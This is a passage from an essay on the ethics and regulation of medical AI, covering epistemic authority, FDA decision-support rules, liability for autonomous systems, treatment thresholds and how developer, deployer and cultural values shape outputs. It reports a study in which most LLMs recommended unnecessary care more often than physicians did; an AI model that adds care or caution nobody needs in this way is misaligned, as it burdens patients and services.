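Much of the weighing is a question of what the patient wants, not of moral expertise. Whether a small chance of a longer life is worth six months of nausea depends largely on what she wants from those months, and she usually knows more about that than anyone else. Funer (2022), in *The Deception of Certainty*, says that evaluating the options is ultimately the patient's task, but that in most cases she can't apply her own values and goals without the physician's information and experience. Patients can also misjudge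 how they will feel, for example by overestimating how miserable life with a stoma bag will be. A doctor or machine with information about how other patients adapted can correct that forecast, and it makes sense to defer on that point because how people adapt is a question of fact.

A machine can also help the patient with the weighing without acting as an authority on it, for example by prompting her to say what she fears most or pointing out a consequence she hadn't considered. Both Hills and Zagzebski could accept this help, because the patient ends up with reasons she understands. If she learns that her chance of having the disease is 29%, she can decide whether that is high enough for her to accept the treatment and its side effects.

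## When a system is a tool and when it is an agent

A clinician can weigh a system's recommendation against her own opinion only if she sees it before it affects the patient. Some medical systems now act without this review, and people disagree about whether they are still tools. The disagreement is partly technical, about how much a system does without a person's approval, and partly ethical, about who can answer for the result. A system can do a great deal without approval and still not be answerable for any of it.

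### Goals, steps, checks and stopping

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), a paper from Google, describes AI systems as increasingly "agentic", meaning they can carry out multi-step tasks, browse the web and act for a user with little input. To judge how agentic a medical system is, it helps to ask who sets its goal, who chooses the steps towards it, who can check the output before it takes effect, and who can stop it.

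The most independent system in the table below is an AI that renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The state of Utah and the company Doctronic announced a pilot of it in January 2026. The pilot covers about 190 common medicines and excludes controlled drugs such as opioids. Under the plan, doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and the system could then renew prescriptions in that class without a doctor approving each one.

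| System | Who sets the goal | Who chooses the steps | Who can check the output in time | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stethoscope | The clinician | The clinician | The clinician, who interprets the sounds herself | The clinician |
| Score for the risk of a heart attack | The developer, who chose what to predict | The developer, who fixed the formula | The clinician | The clinician |
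| Diagnostic LLM | The person asking, within the developer's limits | The model | A clinician usually can, a patient often can't | The person asking |
| Prescription-renewal system | The company and the state | The system, within a protocol | Doctors at first, later only the pharmacist in most cases | The company, the state, or the pharmacist for a single prescription |

The answers for a given system can conflict. DERM, the classifier that the NHS uses for skin lesions, runs the same fixed calculation on every photograph, so it chooses no steps. Yet its "benign" label takes a patient off the urgent pathway without a dermatologist's review. Microsoft's MAI-DxO chooses its own questions and tests, but its comparisons with doctors used case files rather than live patients. By the usual engineering definition, MAI-DxO is much more of an agent than DERM, although a mistake by DERM could do far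 more harm than a mistake in a simulation.

A patient's safety depends less on how many steps a system chooses than on whether somebody can check the result in time. That depends on the person as well as the software. A doctor who asks an LLM about lupus can use it as a tool, because she can compare the reply with the patient's record and a textbook. The same model is closer to an adviser for a patient who asks it at night whether to go to hospital, because the patient can decide whether to follow its advice but usually can't check it.

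AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes, are harder to classify. They resemble tools in that the doctor reads and signs the draft, but *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* classes them as agents because they select, structure and phrase the information on which later decisions rest. A doctor can easily correct a wrong dose in the draft, but she is less likely to notice that it omits something the patient mentioned in passing. Another doctor who opens the record a month later has no way of noticing the omission.

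The power to stop a system is useful only to someone who knows it has gone wrong. A doctor can tell at once that a stethoscope is broken, but a mistaken prescription renewal may not come to light until weeks later, when the patient falls ill. By then the system may have made the same mistake for many other people.

### Whether a machine can be an expert

Philosophers have mostly drawn the boundary in a different place, by asking what kind of thing a medical AI system is. In *AI as an Epistemic Technology* (2023), Ramón Alvarado starts from the problem that nearly anything can help people acquire knowledge. On a loose enough definition, the coffee maker in a laboratory would be a technology of inquiry because it keeps the researchers awake. He narrows the category by looking at what people design a technology to do. AI belongs in it, he argues, because people design it:

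- for use in inquiry;
- to manipulate epistemic content, such as data;
- to do so through epistemic operations, such as prediction and analysis.

A drug does not meet these conditions because it works through chemistry and its purpose is care. A stethoscope is used for inquiry but does not analyze anything. DERM meets all three conditions.

Alvarado classifies a system by what it was designed to do, whether or not it does it well. A classifier that got most moles wrong would still be an epistemic technology, just as a broken corkscrew is still a corkscrew. So classifying a system this way can't establish that it is an authority. Alvarado allows that such systems may be epistemic agents in their own right, since they carry out epistemic tasks for us, but he doesn't think this implies that they have beliefs. If we trust them at all, he says, we should trust them only as sources of information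 and not in the way we trust a person.

In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue that AI systems cannot be experts, however accurate they are. They draw on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge by the intellectual abilities of the person who has it. On their account, an expert needs a relation to understanding that AI systems lack, and abilities they don't display. Kerasidou and Kerasidou summarise this understanding as the ability to recognise that something is true, appreciate why its truth matters, and act on it. *New Publication*, a summary from the Zurich institute for biomedical ethics (IBME), adds that the argument covers LLMs, and that AI can have only weak authority in certain contexts.

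The requirement to act on the truth is no longer much of an obstacle. A system that orders a test, gets the result and changes its diagnosis does something very like acting on what it has learned. Ferrario and colleagues could reply that this is only an imitation because nothing matters to the system. That may be right, but the argument then rests on the system's failure to appreciate why truth matters, which is much harder to test than its accuracy. This failure also seems less relevant to the woman with the mole, who wants to know whether to believe the label. For that purpose, it matters only if it makes the system less reliable or its mistakes harder to correct.

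Ferrario and colleagues also make a positive proposal based on the theory of distributed cognition, according to which a group of people and instruments can do thinking that no member does alone. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins's standard example is a navy ship, where several sailors work out the ship's position together by taking bearings, passing on numbers and drawing lines on a chart. Ferrario and colleagues argue that a person who successfully appropriates an AI system similarly forms a hybrid agent with it. This hybrid can be both an expert and an authority, and they think it is the hybrid that people should trust.

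The proposal fits a radiologist who uses software on a chest scan and rechecks the neighbouring slices when its result differs from hers. But the word "successfully" matters, because GPT-4 alone outscored the doctors who used it in the 2024 trial. The proposal also suits patients better than doctors, because a patient can defer to the pair, while the doctor in it still has to decide how far to follow the software. And when DERM labels a lesion benign and the patient goes home, there is no hybrid because no clinician is involved.

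**Functional accounts** drop the requirement of understanding and define authority by what a source does for the people who consult it. Bell describes Rico Hauswald's account, which starts from the fact that people already defer to things that have no beliefs or don't testify. Hauswald therefore proposes that a source is an authority on a question if facts about it are a strong enough sign of the truth that you should believe what they indicate. An accurate classifier easily meets this definition.

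Bell objects that tree rings would also qualify, since they reliably indicate a tree's age, and he thinks it absurd to call them an authority. The objection shows that Hauswald's definition is too broad, but not that authority requires beliefs. Jäger's definition, for example, also requires an authority to be able and prepared to help the person who consults it. If "prepared" can mean that somebody has set the source up to answer people's questions, then DERM meets this requirement and tree rings don't. A thermometer might meet it too, but that seems acceptable, because a parent who believes a thermometer over her own hand on a child's forehead is deferring to it.

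Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, come close to this position. They defend the analogy between AI and human experts against a critic, Boisseau, by saying that it was meant to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not to prove that AI is an expert. They also suggest that a system might be both a scientific instrument and an expert. Their disagreement with Ferrario and colleagues, who also concede AI some weak authority, is therefore smaller than it looks. But neither account implies that an accurate system can answer for its mistakes.

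### What it takes to be answerable

Suppose a GP renews a blood-pressure drug without noticing a recent test that shows the patient's kidneys are failing. The patient can ask her why. She can say what she looked at and what she missed, and admit that she should have checked. She can apologise, her insurer can compensate the patient, and her regulator can make her retrain or stop her practising. The patient can resent what she did and perhaps forgive her.

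If a renewal system makes the same mistake, some of this can still happen. The system can generate an apology, its developer can correct the fault, and the company can pay. But the system doesn't lose money or a career. Bell lists several human features with no counterpart in AI systems, including facing the practical consequences of one's judgements and being someone others can sensibly resent or be disappointed in. These features matter a great deal for deciding whom to blame, though not much for deciding whether to believe an output.

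Courts hold companies liable even though companies have no feelings either, but a company has assets that a court can take and directors who can change what it does. Legal liability requires less than moral responsibility, and a legislature could attach liability to anything with enough money behind it. It could require an AI system to carry its own insurance, but somebody would have to pay the premiums, and it would be simpler to make that person or company liable in the first place.

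The difference also affects trust. In *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, Koskinen (2023) reports a widely accepted view that scientists who depend on colleagues' work they can't check need to trust those colleagues, not merely rely on them. On this view, trust is possible only between agents who can be held accountable. If the same is true in medicine, a patient can rely on DERM's label, but she has to place her trust in the health service that chose DERM and the company that makes it. She would then need to know who those bodies are, although the label would be no less likely to be true.

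### How American law defines a tool

American law distinguishes tools from other medical software in its own way. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which include software whose maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. As FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains, a law of December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, took some decision-support software out of that category. To qualify, the maker must intend the software to meet four criteria:

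- It does not process medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as heart traces.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it.

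The second criterion is easy to meet. The first separates products that do much the same job. A program that totals the checklist for moles from findings a GP types in might escape regulation as a device, but one that analyses a photograph of the same mole can't. This makes some sense, because the GP can check each finding she entered but not what the program measured in the image. It is still a rough guide to what she can check, since an LLM that works only from typed findings may be as hard to follow as an image classifier.

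The FDA relaxed its reading of the third criterion in January 2026. Under its 2022 guidance, software had to offer the clinician options, and a program that gave a single recommendation counted as a device. The FDA now does not intend to enforce the device rules against such a program if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls it unusual to make changes of this size without asking for public comment, and quotes the FDA's commissioner as saying the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The FDA published the revised guidance on 6 January and replaced it with another version on 29 January. The guidance isn't binding,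 but companies rely on it to predict what the FDA will do.

Some of the FDA's examples are uncontroversial, such as a program that suggests one antibiotic for a doctor to consider. A more debatable example is a program that assigns a patient with chronic low back pain to either conservative treatment or referral to a spinal surgeon. The facts alone probably can't leave only one appropriate option here. Two patients with identical scans and symptoms might reasonably choose differently if one dreads surgery and the other can no longer work. A developer that decides in advance which option is appropriate has already done some of the weighing, and the clinician sees only the result.

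The fourth criterion comes closest to the ordinary idea of a tool. The FDA recommends that the maker meet it by explaining in plain language which information the software needs, how it reaches a recommendation, what data it was built from and how well it performed in testing. The software should also point out missing or unexpected data for the particular patient. The clinician needs enough information to judge whether the recommendation suits that patient, but she doesn't have to follow the calculation.

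A clinician also needs time to review a recommendation independently. The FDA doesn't accept that she can do this for a critical, urgent decision, and notes that people in a hurry rely too readily on automated suggestions. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can therefore fall outside the device rules, but it remains a device if it predicts trouble in the next 24 hours. This distinction is sensible and applies however capable the clinician is.

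The criterion's weakness is that it concerns what the maker intends and not what clinicians do. Some radiologists in Lebovitz's study accepted or dismissed their software's output without examining it. A program that gave its users every means of checking could meet the criterion even if none of them checked. The FDA says some developers may need to test whether users can review the recommendations, but users who can review them in a test may not do so on a busy ward.

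Software that makes recommendations to patients doesn't qualify for the exemption. The FDA treats it as a device, though the agency chooses not to enforce device rules for some low-risk products. A general-purpose chatbot can still fall outside the definition if its maker doesn't intend it for diagnosis or treatment, even if many users ask it for that. Patients, who are the least able to check an answer, may therefore get one from a product that no device regulator has reviewed.

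### Systems that act without a clinician

A device can operate without a clinician in charge. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's retinas. The software reports either that the patient has more than mild disease and should see an eye specialist, or that the result is negative and the patient should return in a year. No specialist has to interpret the photographs. In a trial of 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, the software detected about 87% of those with more than mild disease and gave a negative result for about 90% of the rest.

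The company behind the software has accepted liability for its performance. Since 2019 the American Medical Association has also held that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for failures and misdiagnoses, and should insure themselves against it. This arrangement is reasonable because the staff who take the photographs aren't trained to read them, so it would be unfair to blame them for a wrong result, and because the company is best able to reduce errors.

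Kerasidou and Kerasidou mention NICE's approval of a skin-cancer system that can work autonomously as a sign that people still think of AI as comparable to health professionals, but the approval doesn't depend on that idea. Laboratories have long used software to release routine blood results that no person has looked at, and nobody thinks of that software as comparable to a health professional. If autonomy is defensible for skin lesions and retinas, it is because the task is narrow, the possible outputs are few, and researchers can compare them with what specialists or biopsies find.

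The Utah pilot involves a broader task, because a doctor who renews a prescription can also notice that the patient has new symptoms, no longer needs the drug or has started taking another that interacts with it. To match this, the system has to ask the right questions and recognise when to send the patient to a doctor. A high rate of agreement with doctors would not be enough to show that it does so, because most renewals are straightforward. The important cases are the rare patients who should not get the drug, and 250 reviewed renewals may include very few of them. If one renewal in 200 were dangerous, a batch of 250 would have about a 29% chance of including none.

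The legal position is also less settled than for retinal screening. In the United States, states decide who may practise medicine and the FDA regulates medical devices, so a system that takes over part of a doctor's job falls under both. Utah runs the pilot under a programme that temporarily relaxes state rules for AI companies in return for oversight, but the state can't waive federal law.

Some people would deal with this by licensing AI systems to practise medicine. In January 2025, David Schweikert, an Arizona congressman, introduced a bill that would let an AI system qualify as a practitioner able to prescribe drugs if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it. His similar bill of 2023 had expired without a vote. In a 2025 article in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Eric Bressman and colleagues discussed licensing clinical AI much as states license doctors.

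Parts of the analogy are useful. A licence can define what the holder may do, require a period of supervised practice and let a regulator withdraw permission, which would suit a system such as Utah's better than a single approval before sale. But a company can replace the model behind its product overnight, while a doctor who passes an examination will have much the same abilities next month. Suspending a faulty system might also leave a whole state's patients without their usual source of prescriptions, whereas removing a bad doctor affects only that doctor's patients. Finally, licensing works on doctors partly because they fear losing their licences. Software has no such fear, so the threat has to be directed at the company, which calling the system a "practitioner" could obscure.

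### When the clinician in charge cannot check

Putting a clinician in charge of every system would let a hospital avoid many of these questions only if the clinician had time to review each decision. Suppose a hospital asks a GP to approve 120 automated prescription renewals an hour. She has 30 seconds for each, enough to read the name of the drug but not to look through the record. Unless something looks obviously wrong, the system in practice makes the decision, even though it is officially hers.

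Madeleine Clare Elish, another anthropologist, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system may absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and its makers.

People are usually responsible for a mistake only if they had some control over it and either knew or should have known about it. If the GP had ten minutes and the kidney test was on her screen, the bad renewal is her fault. If she had 30 seconds, or the software didn't show her the test, most of the fault lies with the managers who set the pace or the developers who designed the display. She may still be partly at fault, because she agreed to sign for decisions she knew she wasn't making. That depends on whether she could have refused, and a senior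 partner can refuse more easily than a trainee.

*Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing* (2025) takes a stricter view, arguing that researchers who hand over intellectual work to AI-based enhancements remain just as responsible for mistakes in the finished work, though they may sometimes share the responsibility with the designers. This view suits research, where an author generally chooses what to delegate and can delay publication until she has checked the work. A clinician often can do neither, because her employer bought the system and the patient is waiting.

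Doctors could also be liable both for following a wrong recommendation and for failing to use an accurate system that was available, according to *Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care* (Aiersilan, 2026). Aiersilan points out that American law separates malpractice (whether the doctor fell below the standard of care), vicarious liability (whether the hospital answers for its staff) and product liability (whether the software was defective). When a doctor and a program produce a diagnosis together, it is hard to say which of these applies. A patient may have to sue under all three, and each defendant has a reason to blame the others.

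European law will make one of these routes easier. A new product liability directive, which member states must apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, explicitly counts software as a product. Courts will be able to presume that a product was defective if a defect is likely but the product's technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the injured person to prove. The EU's AI Act also classes medical AI as high-risk and requires human oversight of it, as Aiersilan notes. Such oversight would do little good if the person responsible had only 30 seconds per patient. These duties will not start before December 2027, because an amending law postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

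Aiersilan proposes treating the physician and the AI system as one unit, which he calls a dyad, that makes the final diagnosis and is responsible for it. The physician would see both the patient's data and the system's ranked list of diagnoses, then have to endorse or override the list and justify her choice. He also wants hospitals to protect clinicians who override a flawed recommendation after critical review, and to check systems for reliability and fairness before buying them.

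It makes sense to judge the performance of the physician and the AI system as a pair, because patients receive their joint decision. Hospitals should therefore test the pair, and a court might reasonably ask whether it met the standard of a careful doctor using a good system. The required justification would also give the court a record of what the physician thought. In these respects the dyad resembles the hybrid expert that Ferrario and colleagues describe.

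The dyad works much less well for assigning responsibility. Two partners in a firm can share a debt because each has money and can be sued. In the dyad, only the physician has a licence to lose or can be called to explain herself. Aiersilan in effect concedes this by leaving "formal moral responsibility" with her. The company that built the system and the hospital that set her workload are outside the dyad, although they had more influence than she did over whether she could check the system's output. Unless the law holds them responsible separately, a joint responsibility will fall on the physician alone, as we would expect from Elish's account.

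A better approach would base blame on whether the clinician could check the system's output. The FDA already assumes that a clinician can't independently review an urgent recommendation, and the same assumption could apply to blame. A clinician should answer for missing a mistake if she had the information, training and time to catch it. Otherwise, the hospital should answer for the arrangement and the developer for the software, even if she signed the prescription. Hospitals would have to record how long clinicians spend on each output and how often they change one. If the GP approved 120 renewals an hour for a year and overrode none of them, the records would suggest that she was not really supervising the system, and her employer could have known it.

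## How personal and cultural values enter an output

Developers, hospitals and insurers share responsibility for a system's mistakes because they decide so much about it before any clinician sees its output. They decide, for example, which outcomes the system predicts and how likely a disease must be before the system advises treatment. These decisions shape the system's recommendations even when it makes no mistake.

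An influence on a system is personal if it can be traced to particular individuals, such as the radiologist who labelled a scan. It is cultural if a group such as a profession or a country shares it. To tell the two apart, we can ask how a colleague would have labelled the same scan. The influence is personal if the colleague might well have chosen another label, and cultural if anyone with the same training would have chosen the same one. Many influences are partly personal and partly cultural.

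| Step | Who makes the choice | Kind of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Recording patients and outcomes | Researchers, hospitals and funders | Mostly cultural |
| Labelling the data | Clinicians, sometimes patients | Both |
| Rating a model's answers | People the developer hires | Both |
| Instructing the model | A small team at the developer | Mostly personal |
| Adapting the product | The hospital, insurer or company that deploys it | Both, since a few people write instructions that serve the organisation |
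| Asking the question | The patient or clinician | Personal in its wording, cultural in its language |

### From a probability to a recommendation

Values are easiest to see where an estimate becomes a recommendation. Doctors must often decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *How do physicians decide to treat* gives the example of a sore throat that may come from a streptococcal infection, which antibiotics can treat. Doctors mostly weigh such cases by intuition, but the threshold model makes the weighing explicit by calculating the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good.

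*The threshold model revisited* starts from four possible results and gives each a utility. An ill patient may receive treatment (U1) or go without it (U3), and a healthy patient may receive treatment (U2) or go without it (U4). If the probability of disease is p, the expected utilities are:

- treating: p × U1 + (1 − p) × U2
- not treating: p × U3 + (1 − p) × U4

Call the benefit of treating an ill person B, which is U1 − U3, and the harm of treating a healthy person H, which is U4 − U2. The two options are equally good when p × B = (1 − p) × H. Solving for p gives the threshold:

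p = H / (H + B)

Above this probability, treatment is the better choice. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives the same formula as 1 / (1 + B/H), which shows that the threshold depends only on the ratio of benefit (B) to harm (H). The threshold is 10% if B is nine times H, and 25% if B is three times H.

Among 100 patients who each have a 20% probability of disease, 20 are ill and 80 are healthy. If treating an ill person does nine units of good and treating a healthy person does one unit of harm, treating all 100 does 180 units of good and 80 of harm. If treating an ill person does only three units of good, the total good falls to 60 and the harm is still 80. Such a patient should therefore be treated under the first set of values but not the second, although the chance of illness and the effects of treatment are the same in both cases. England's 3% threshold for urgent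 cancer referrals fits the same formula.

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, who devised the model, added a second threshold in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). When a test is available, a doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test in between. Both thresholds depend partly on the benefits and harms of the treatment. So how those outcomes are weighed can also affect whether a patient gets a test, and therefore how much anyone knows about her illness.

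Philosophers of science make this point more generally in the argument from inductive risk. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept hypotheses, because they can report a probability and leave the decision to other people.

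Rudner's argument applies to a classifier that prints "benign", because somebody had to choose the point at which the label changes. A classifier that prints "4%" gives only a probability, as Jeffrey recommended, but a probability can also depend on value judgements. Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that these enter earlier, when scientists decide how to describe their evidence. She discussed a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, in which pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. A pathologist who would rather raise a false alarm than miss a carcinogen may call more of the borderline slides tumours. If developers trained a classifier on that pathologist's labels, it would report higher probabilities of cancer, and a doctor who read "20%" could not tell that the pathologist's preference had raised the number.

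### Patients, outcomes and labels

These choices start early, as the equation that estimates kidney function from a blood test shows. Yu and colleagues point out that most people in the original studies were Black or White, so nobody knew how well the equation worked for many other groups. The researchers then had to choose what the equation should do well, and they chose accuracy, meaning a close match to directly measured kidney function.

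Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the estimate of kidney function for race, categorized as Black or non-Black, because this improved accuracy. The 2009 equation multiplied the result by about 1.16 for Black patients, so an estimate of 18 became 21. In the United States, a patient generally starts accruing waiting time for a transplant once the estimate falls to 20. The adjustment could therefore delay a transplant for a Black patient whose blood test was identical to a non-Black patient's.

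In 2020 major hospitals began to challenge the adjustment because of such delays and because it treated race as a biological fact. A national task force later recommended a new equation, refitted without race, as a compromise between accuracy and equity. Yu and colleagues think that considering only accuracy, or only some of the outcomes, is itself a value judgement. The influence on the original adjustment was mostly cultural, since a different team of American researchers in the same period would probably have recorded race in the same two categories without finding it odd.

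The outcome a system predicts can matter as much as its inputs. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a program that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future costs as a stand-in for need. They found that Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score, because health services spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. The program could therefore predict costs accurately and still direct extra care to the wrong people.

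Choosing labels also means choosing whose judgement the system should learn to reproduce. Radiologists grade arthritis of the knee on a scale that researchers developed decades ago with White British patients. Black patients in the United States often report more pain than their grade would suggest. In 2021 Emma Pierson and colleagues trained a network on knee X-rays to predict patients' reported pain instead of radiologists' grades. It accounted for 43% of the gap in pain between Black patients and others, compared with 9% for the standard grades. Because the patients supplied the labels, the network could learn from signs of damage in the images that the scale evidently left out. Yu and colleagues cite this work as evidence that AI can reduce bias as well as preserve it.

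### Raters, developers and deployers

Building an LLM involves the same kinds of choice and several more. The developer selects the pre-training text and removes some of it, as OpenAI did with erotic content before training GPT-4. The developer also chooses the people who rate the model's answers. For InstructGPT, OpenAI recruited contractors through crowdsourcing websites and screened them for sensitivity to what different demographic groups prefer. The contractors who supplied the model's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time on which answer was better.

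Ratings can depend heavily on the rater's personal taste, but training on many ratings tends to average out one person's quirks. It preserves what most of the raters have in common, including the instructions that the developer gave all of them. Yu and colleagues say this changes the question from which values a model contains to whose values it contains. Some developers now also use a model to rate answers against written principles, and publish those principles. This makes the influence easier to trace, because a few identifiable people wrote the principles.

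A preference learned in training can act as a threshold for recommending care, even if nobody chose that threshold. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked five LLMs and ten physicians whether patients could look after themselves at home, needed to see someone in person, or needed a test or referral. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did. Gourabathina and colleagues suggest this is because developers train models to be generally helpful and harmless without making them consider clinical trade-offs. That is plausible, since a developer may fear a missed illness much more than a wasted appointment. But a model could also send too many people to the doctor because it overestimates their risk of illness, and the recommendation alone doesn't show which explanation is right. The pattern also had exceptions, such as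 Qwen2.5, which recommended less unnecessary care than several other models on the self-care question but made more harmful errors when the wording of some cases changed.

The case of the short 14-year-old boy, which Yu and colleagues use to separate facts from values, also shows that instructions can change a model's output. They asked GPT-4 to respond to the case as the boy's doctor, his insurance company and his parents. The model recommended growth hormone when acting as a paediatric endocrinologist, but gave a scientifically grounded argument for refusing to pay when acting as an insurer's representative, according to Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025).

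In one way this is unremarkable, because the model followed its instructions and a human lawyer could also argue either side. But it is a problem when patients can't see those instructions. If an insurer puts them in a chatbot on its website, the boy's family will read a competent summary of the evidence and may not know that somebody chose which side it would favour. Culture also affects whether he is considered hormone deficient. His growth hormone peaked at 8 in a stimulation test. American doctors usually regard a result above 10 as normal, whereas many other countries use 7. So regardless of how much two centimetres matter to him, he is below the normal range in Boston and within it in much of the world.

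The organisation that deploys a system often has money at stake. Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School, one of Yu's co-authors, estimates that a 3% fall in the rate at which insurers authorise care could redirect billions of dollars if it applied across the health system. In a 2023 class action, plaintiffs accused the American insurer UnitedHealthcare of using a flawed algorithm to deny claims. Whether or not the accusation is true, an insurer has a reason to prefer a higher threshold for approving care than its customers would choose.

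A model doesn't always adopt the values its deployer asks for. In another experiment, described in Harvard Magazine, Kohane decided which patient in each of 200 simulated pairs should have priority, and compared his choices with those of three LLMs. When he showed the models examples of his decisions, GPT-4 agreed with him more often and contradicted its own earlier answers less often, while Claude did the opposite. The results come from older models and one doctor's opinions, but they suggest that a hospital should test whether its examples have had the intended effect.

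### One threshold for every patient

A developer who builds a fixed threshold into a product applies one weighing of outcomes to everybody. McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, worries that this could bring back paternalism, the older style of medicine in which doctors decided what was best and patients went along. Her example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that cancer specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering helped train. It sorted treatments into green (recommended), amber (worth considering) and red (not recommended), and ranked them by disease-free survival, which is how long patients live without their cancer returning.

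Because the system ranked treatments by survival, a patient who would give up some time to avoid months of vomiting got the same list as one who wanted to live as long as possible. Doctors could look up each treatment's side effects, but the patient's feelings about them did not affect the ranking. The emphasis on survival was partly personal, because it came from the staff of one hospital, and partly cultural, because cancer researchers everywhere commonly judge treatments this way.

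One objection is that the list is only advice, which a doctor can discuss with the patient before they choose. McDougall replies that the patient's values should drive the ranking, not just shape the reaction to it. The strength of this reply depends on how doctors use the list. If they usually go with the top option, as the evidence on automation bias suggests some will, the patient's values may never come up. If they read the list as a summary of the evidence on one outcome, it does little harm and may be very useful, as long as its heading names that outcome. McDougall admits that doctors without computers often fail to ask patients what they want, so the program may not have made matters worse.

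IBM sold its Watson health business in 2022, but McDougall's proposed remedy, value-flexible design, is much easier with LLMs. A patient can type that she would rather put up with pain than have another operation. The same flexibility let GPT-4 argue for an insurer, so it protects patients only if they know who else has instructed the model.

In 2022, the philosopher Jonathan Birch and colleagues made a similar case against built-in thresholds, using breast screening as an example. Several programs that read mammograms calculate a continuous score for the likelihood of cancer. A developer could hide the score and have the program recall every woman who scores above a fixed level. Birch and colleagues would prefer to give clinicians the score so that they can choose the threshold with the patient. Alternatively, the program could set the threshold using a questionnaire about how much risk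 she will accept, like those financial advisers give investors. Most of the members of American patient groups they consulted disliked the idea of a person or a program hiding uncertainty from them.

Birch and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties. The wording of a questionnaire can change people's answers. Many women haven't heard of overdiagnosis, the discovery of a cancer that would never have harmed them, so they can't weigh that risk. Others have no preference, so the program still needs a default threshold, and whoever sets it makes a value judgement for all of those women. In a publicly funded service, women who choose a very low threshold will also use up appointments that other patients need, so the service might reasonably let patients choose only within limits.

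Yu and colleagues describe several methods that decision analysts use to turn a patient's preferences into numbers. In the **standard gamble**, the patient chooses between a fixed number of years in poor health and a gamble that offers the same number of years in normal health with probability p, and death otherwise. The analyst varies p until the patient has no preference between the two. If that happens at 0.9, a year in poor health has a utility of 0.9 for that patient. In a **time trade-off**, the patient says how many years in good health they would accept in place of a longer period in poor health.

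These interviews take time, so analysts often use average values from large surveys. The averages are convenient for deciding what a health service should fund, but a program that applies them to one patient replaces her personal values with her society's, which she may not share.

### Whom to tell about a fatal illness

Societies disagree about whether doctors should tell a dying patient the truth or speak to the family first. In 1995 Leslie Blackhall and colleagues published a survey of 800 people aged 65 or over in Los Angeles. They found that 88% of African Americans and 87% of European Americans thought a doctor should tell a patient about a cancer that has spread, compared with 65% of Mexican Americans and 47% of Korean Americans. China's civil code requires doctors to explain a patient's condition to the patient, or to close relatives when telling the patient would be impossible or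 inappropriate.

A culture's values also change over time. When Donald Oken surveyed doctors at a Chicago hospital in 1961, about 90% preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. Dennis Novack and colleagues put similar questions to doctors at a hospital in Rochester, New York, in the late 1970s, and 97% preferred to tell them. Medical writing from both periods can end up in a model's training data.

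Suppose a man's father has terminal lung cancer, and the man asks an LLM how to keep the diagnosis from him. Facts about lung cancer don't determine how it should reply. Advising the man to tell his father puts the father's autonomy first, while helping to plan the secret gives priority to sparing the father distress or to the family's role. Either reply could seem obviously right to the people who rated similar answers in training.

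Most tests of medical advice in different languages have measured accuracy, which doesn't show whether the advice reflects different cultural values. Yiqiao Jin and colleagues (2024), for example, asked LLMs health questions in English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi, and found that the English answers were more correct and more consistent. This seriously disadvantages people who ask in other languages, but a wrong answer in Hindi doesn't necessarily reflect Indian values.

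Research on opinions outside medicine is more relevant. Esin Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave an LLM questions from international surveys and compared its answers with those of people in many countries. By default, its answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. When they asked it to answer as someone from a particular country would, its answers moved towards that country's, though sometimes by repeating stereotypes. Translating the questions did not reliably have this effect. If medical advice works in the same way, a man who asks in Korean about his father may get an answer in Korean that still reflects largely American views. The model is now old, and current ones may behave differently.

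Kohane's Human Values Project aims to fill part of this gap. It will test LLMs in places such as rural India and cities in China and the United States, and compare their decisions with those of local communities. He believes developers can and should adjust models to reflect local differences.

The Los Angeles survey shows the limit of adjusting by culture. A model that assumed every elderly Korean American would want the family to hide the diagnosis would be wrong about nearly half of them. A doctor can avoid this mistake by asking patients, before the results arrive, how much they want to know and who else should be told. A chatbot used only by a patient's son can't ask the father, but it can suggest that someone does.

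### How the user asks

Some differences in how people ask ought to change the advice. If a patient says she dreads surgery, taking this into account improves the recommendation. Her spelling or the amount of emotion in her message usually should not matter, unless it is a sign of how ill she is.

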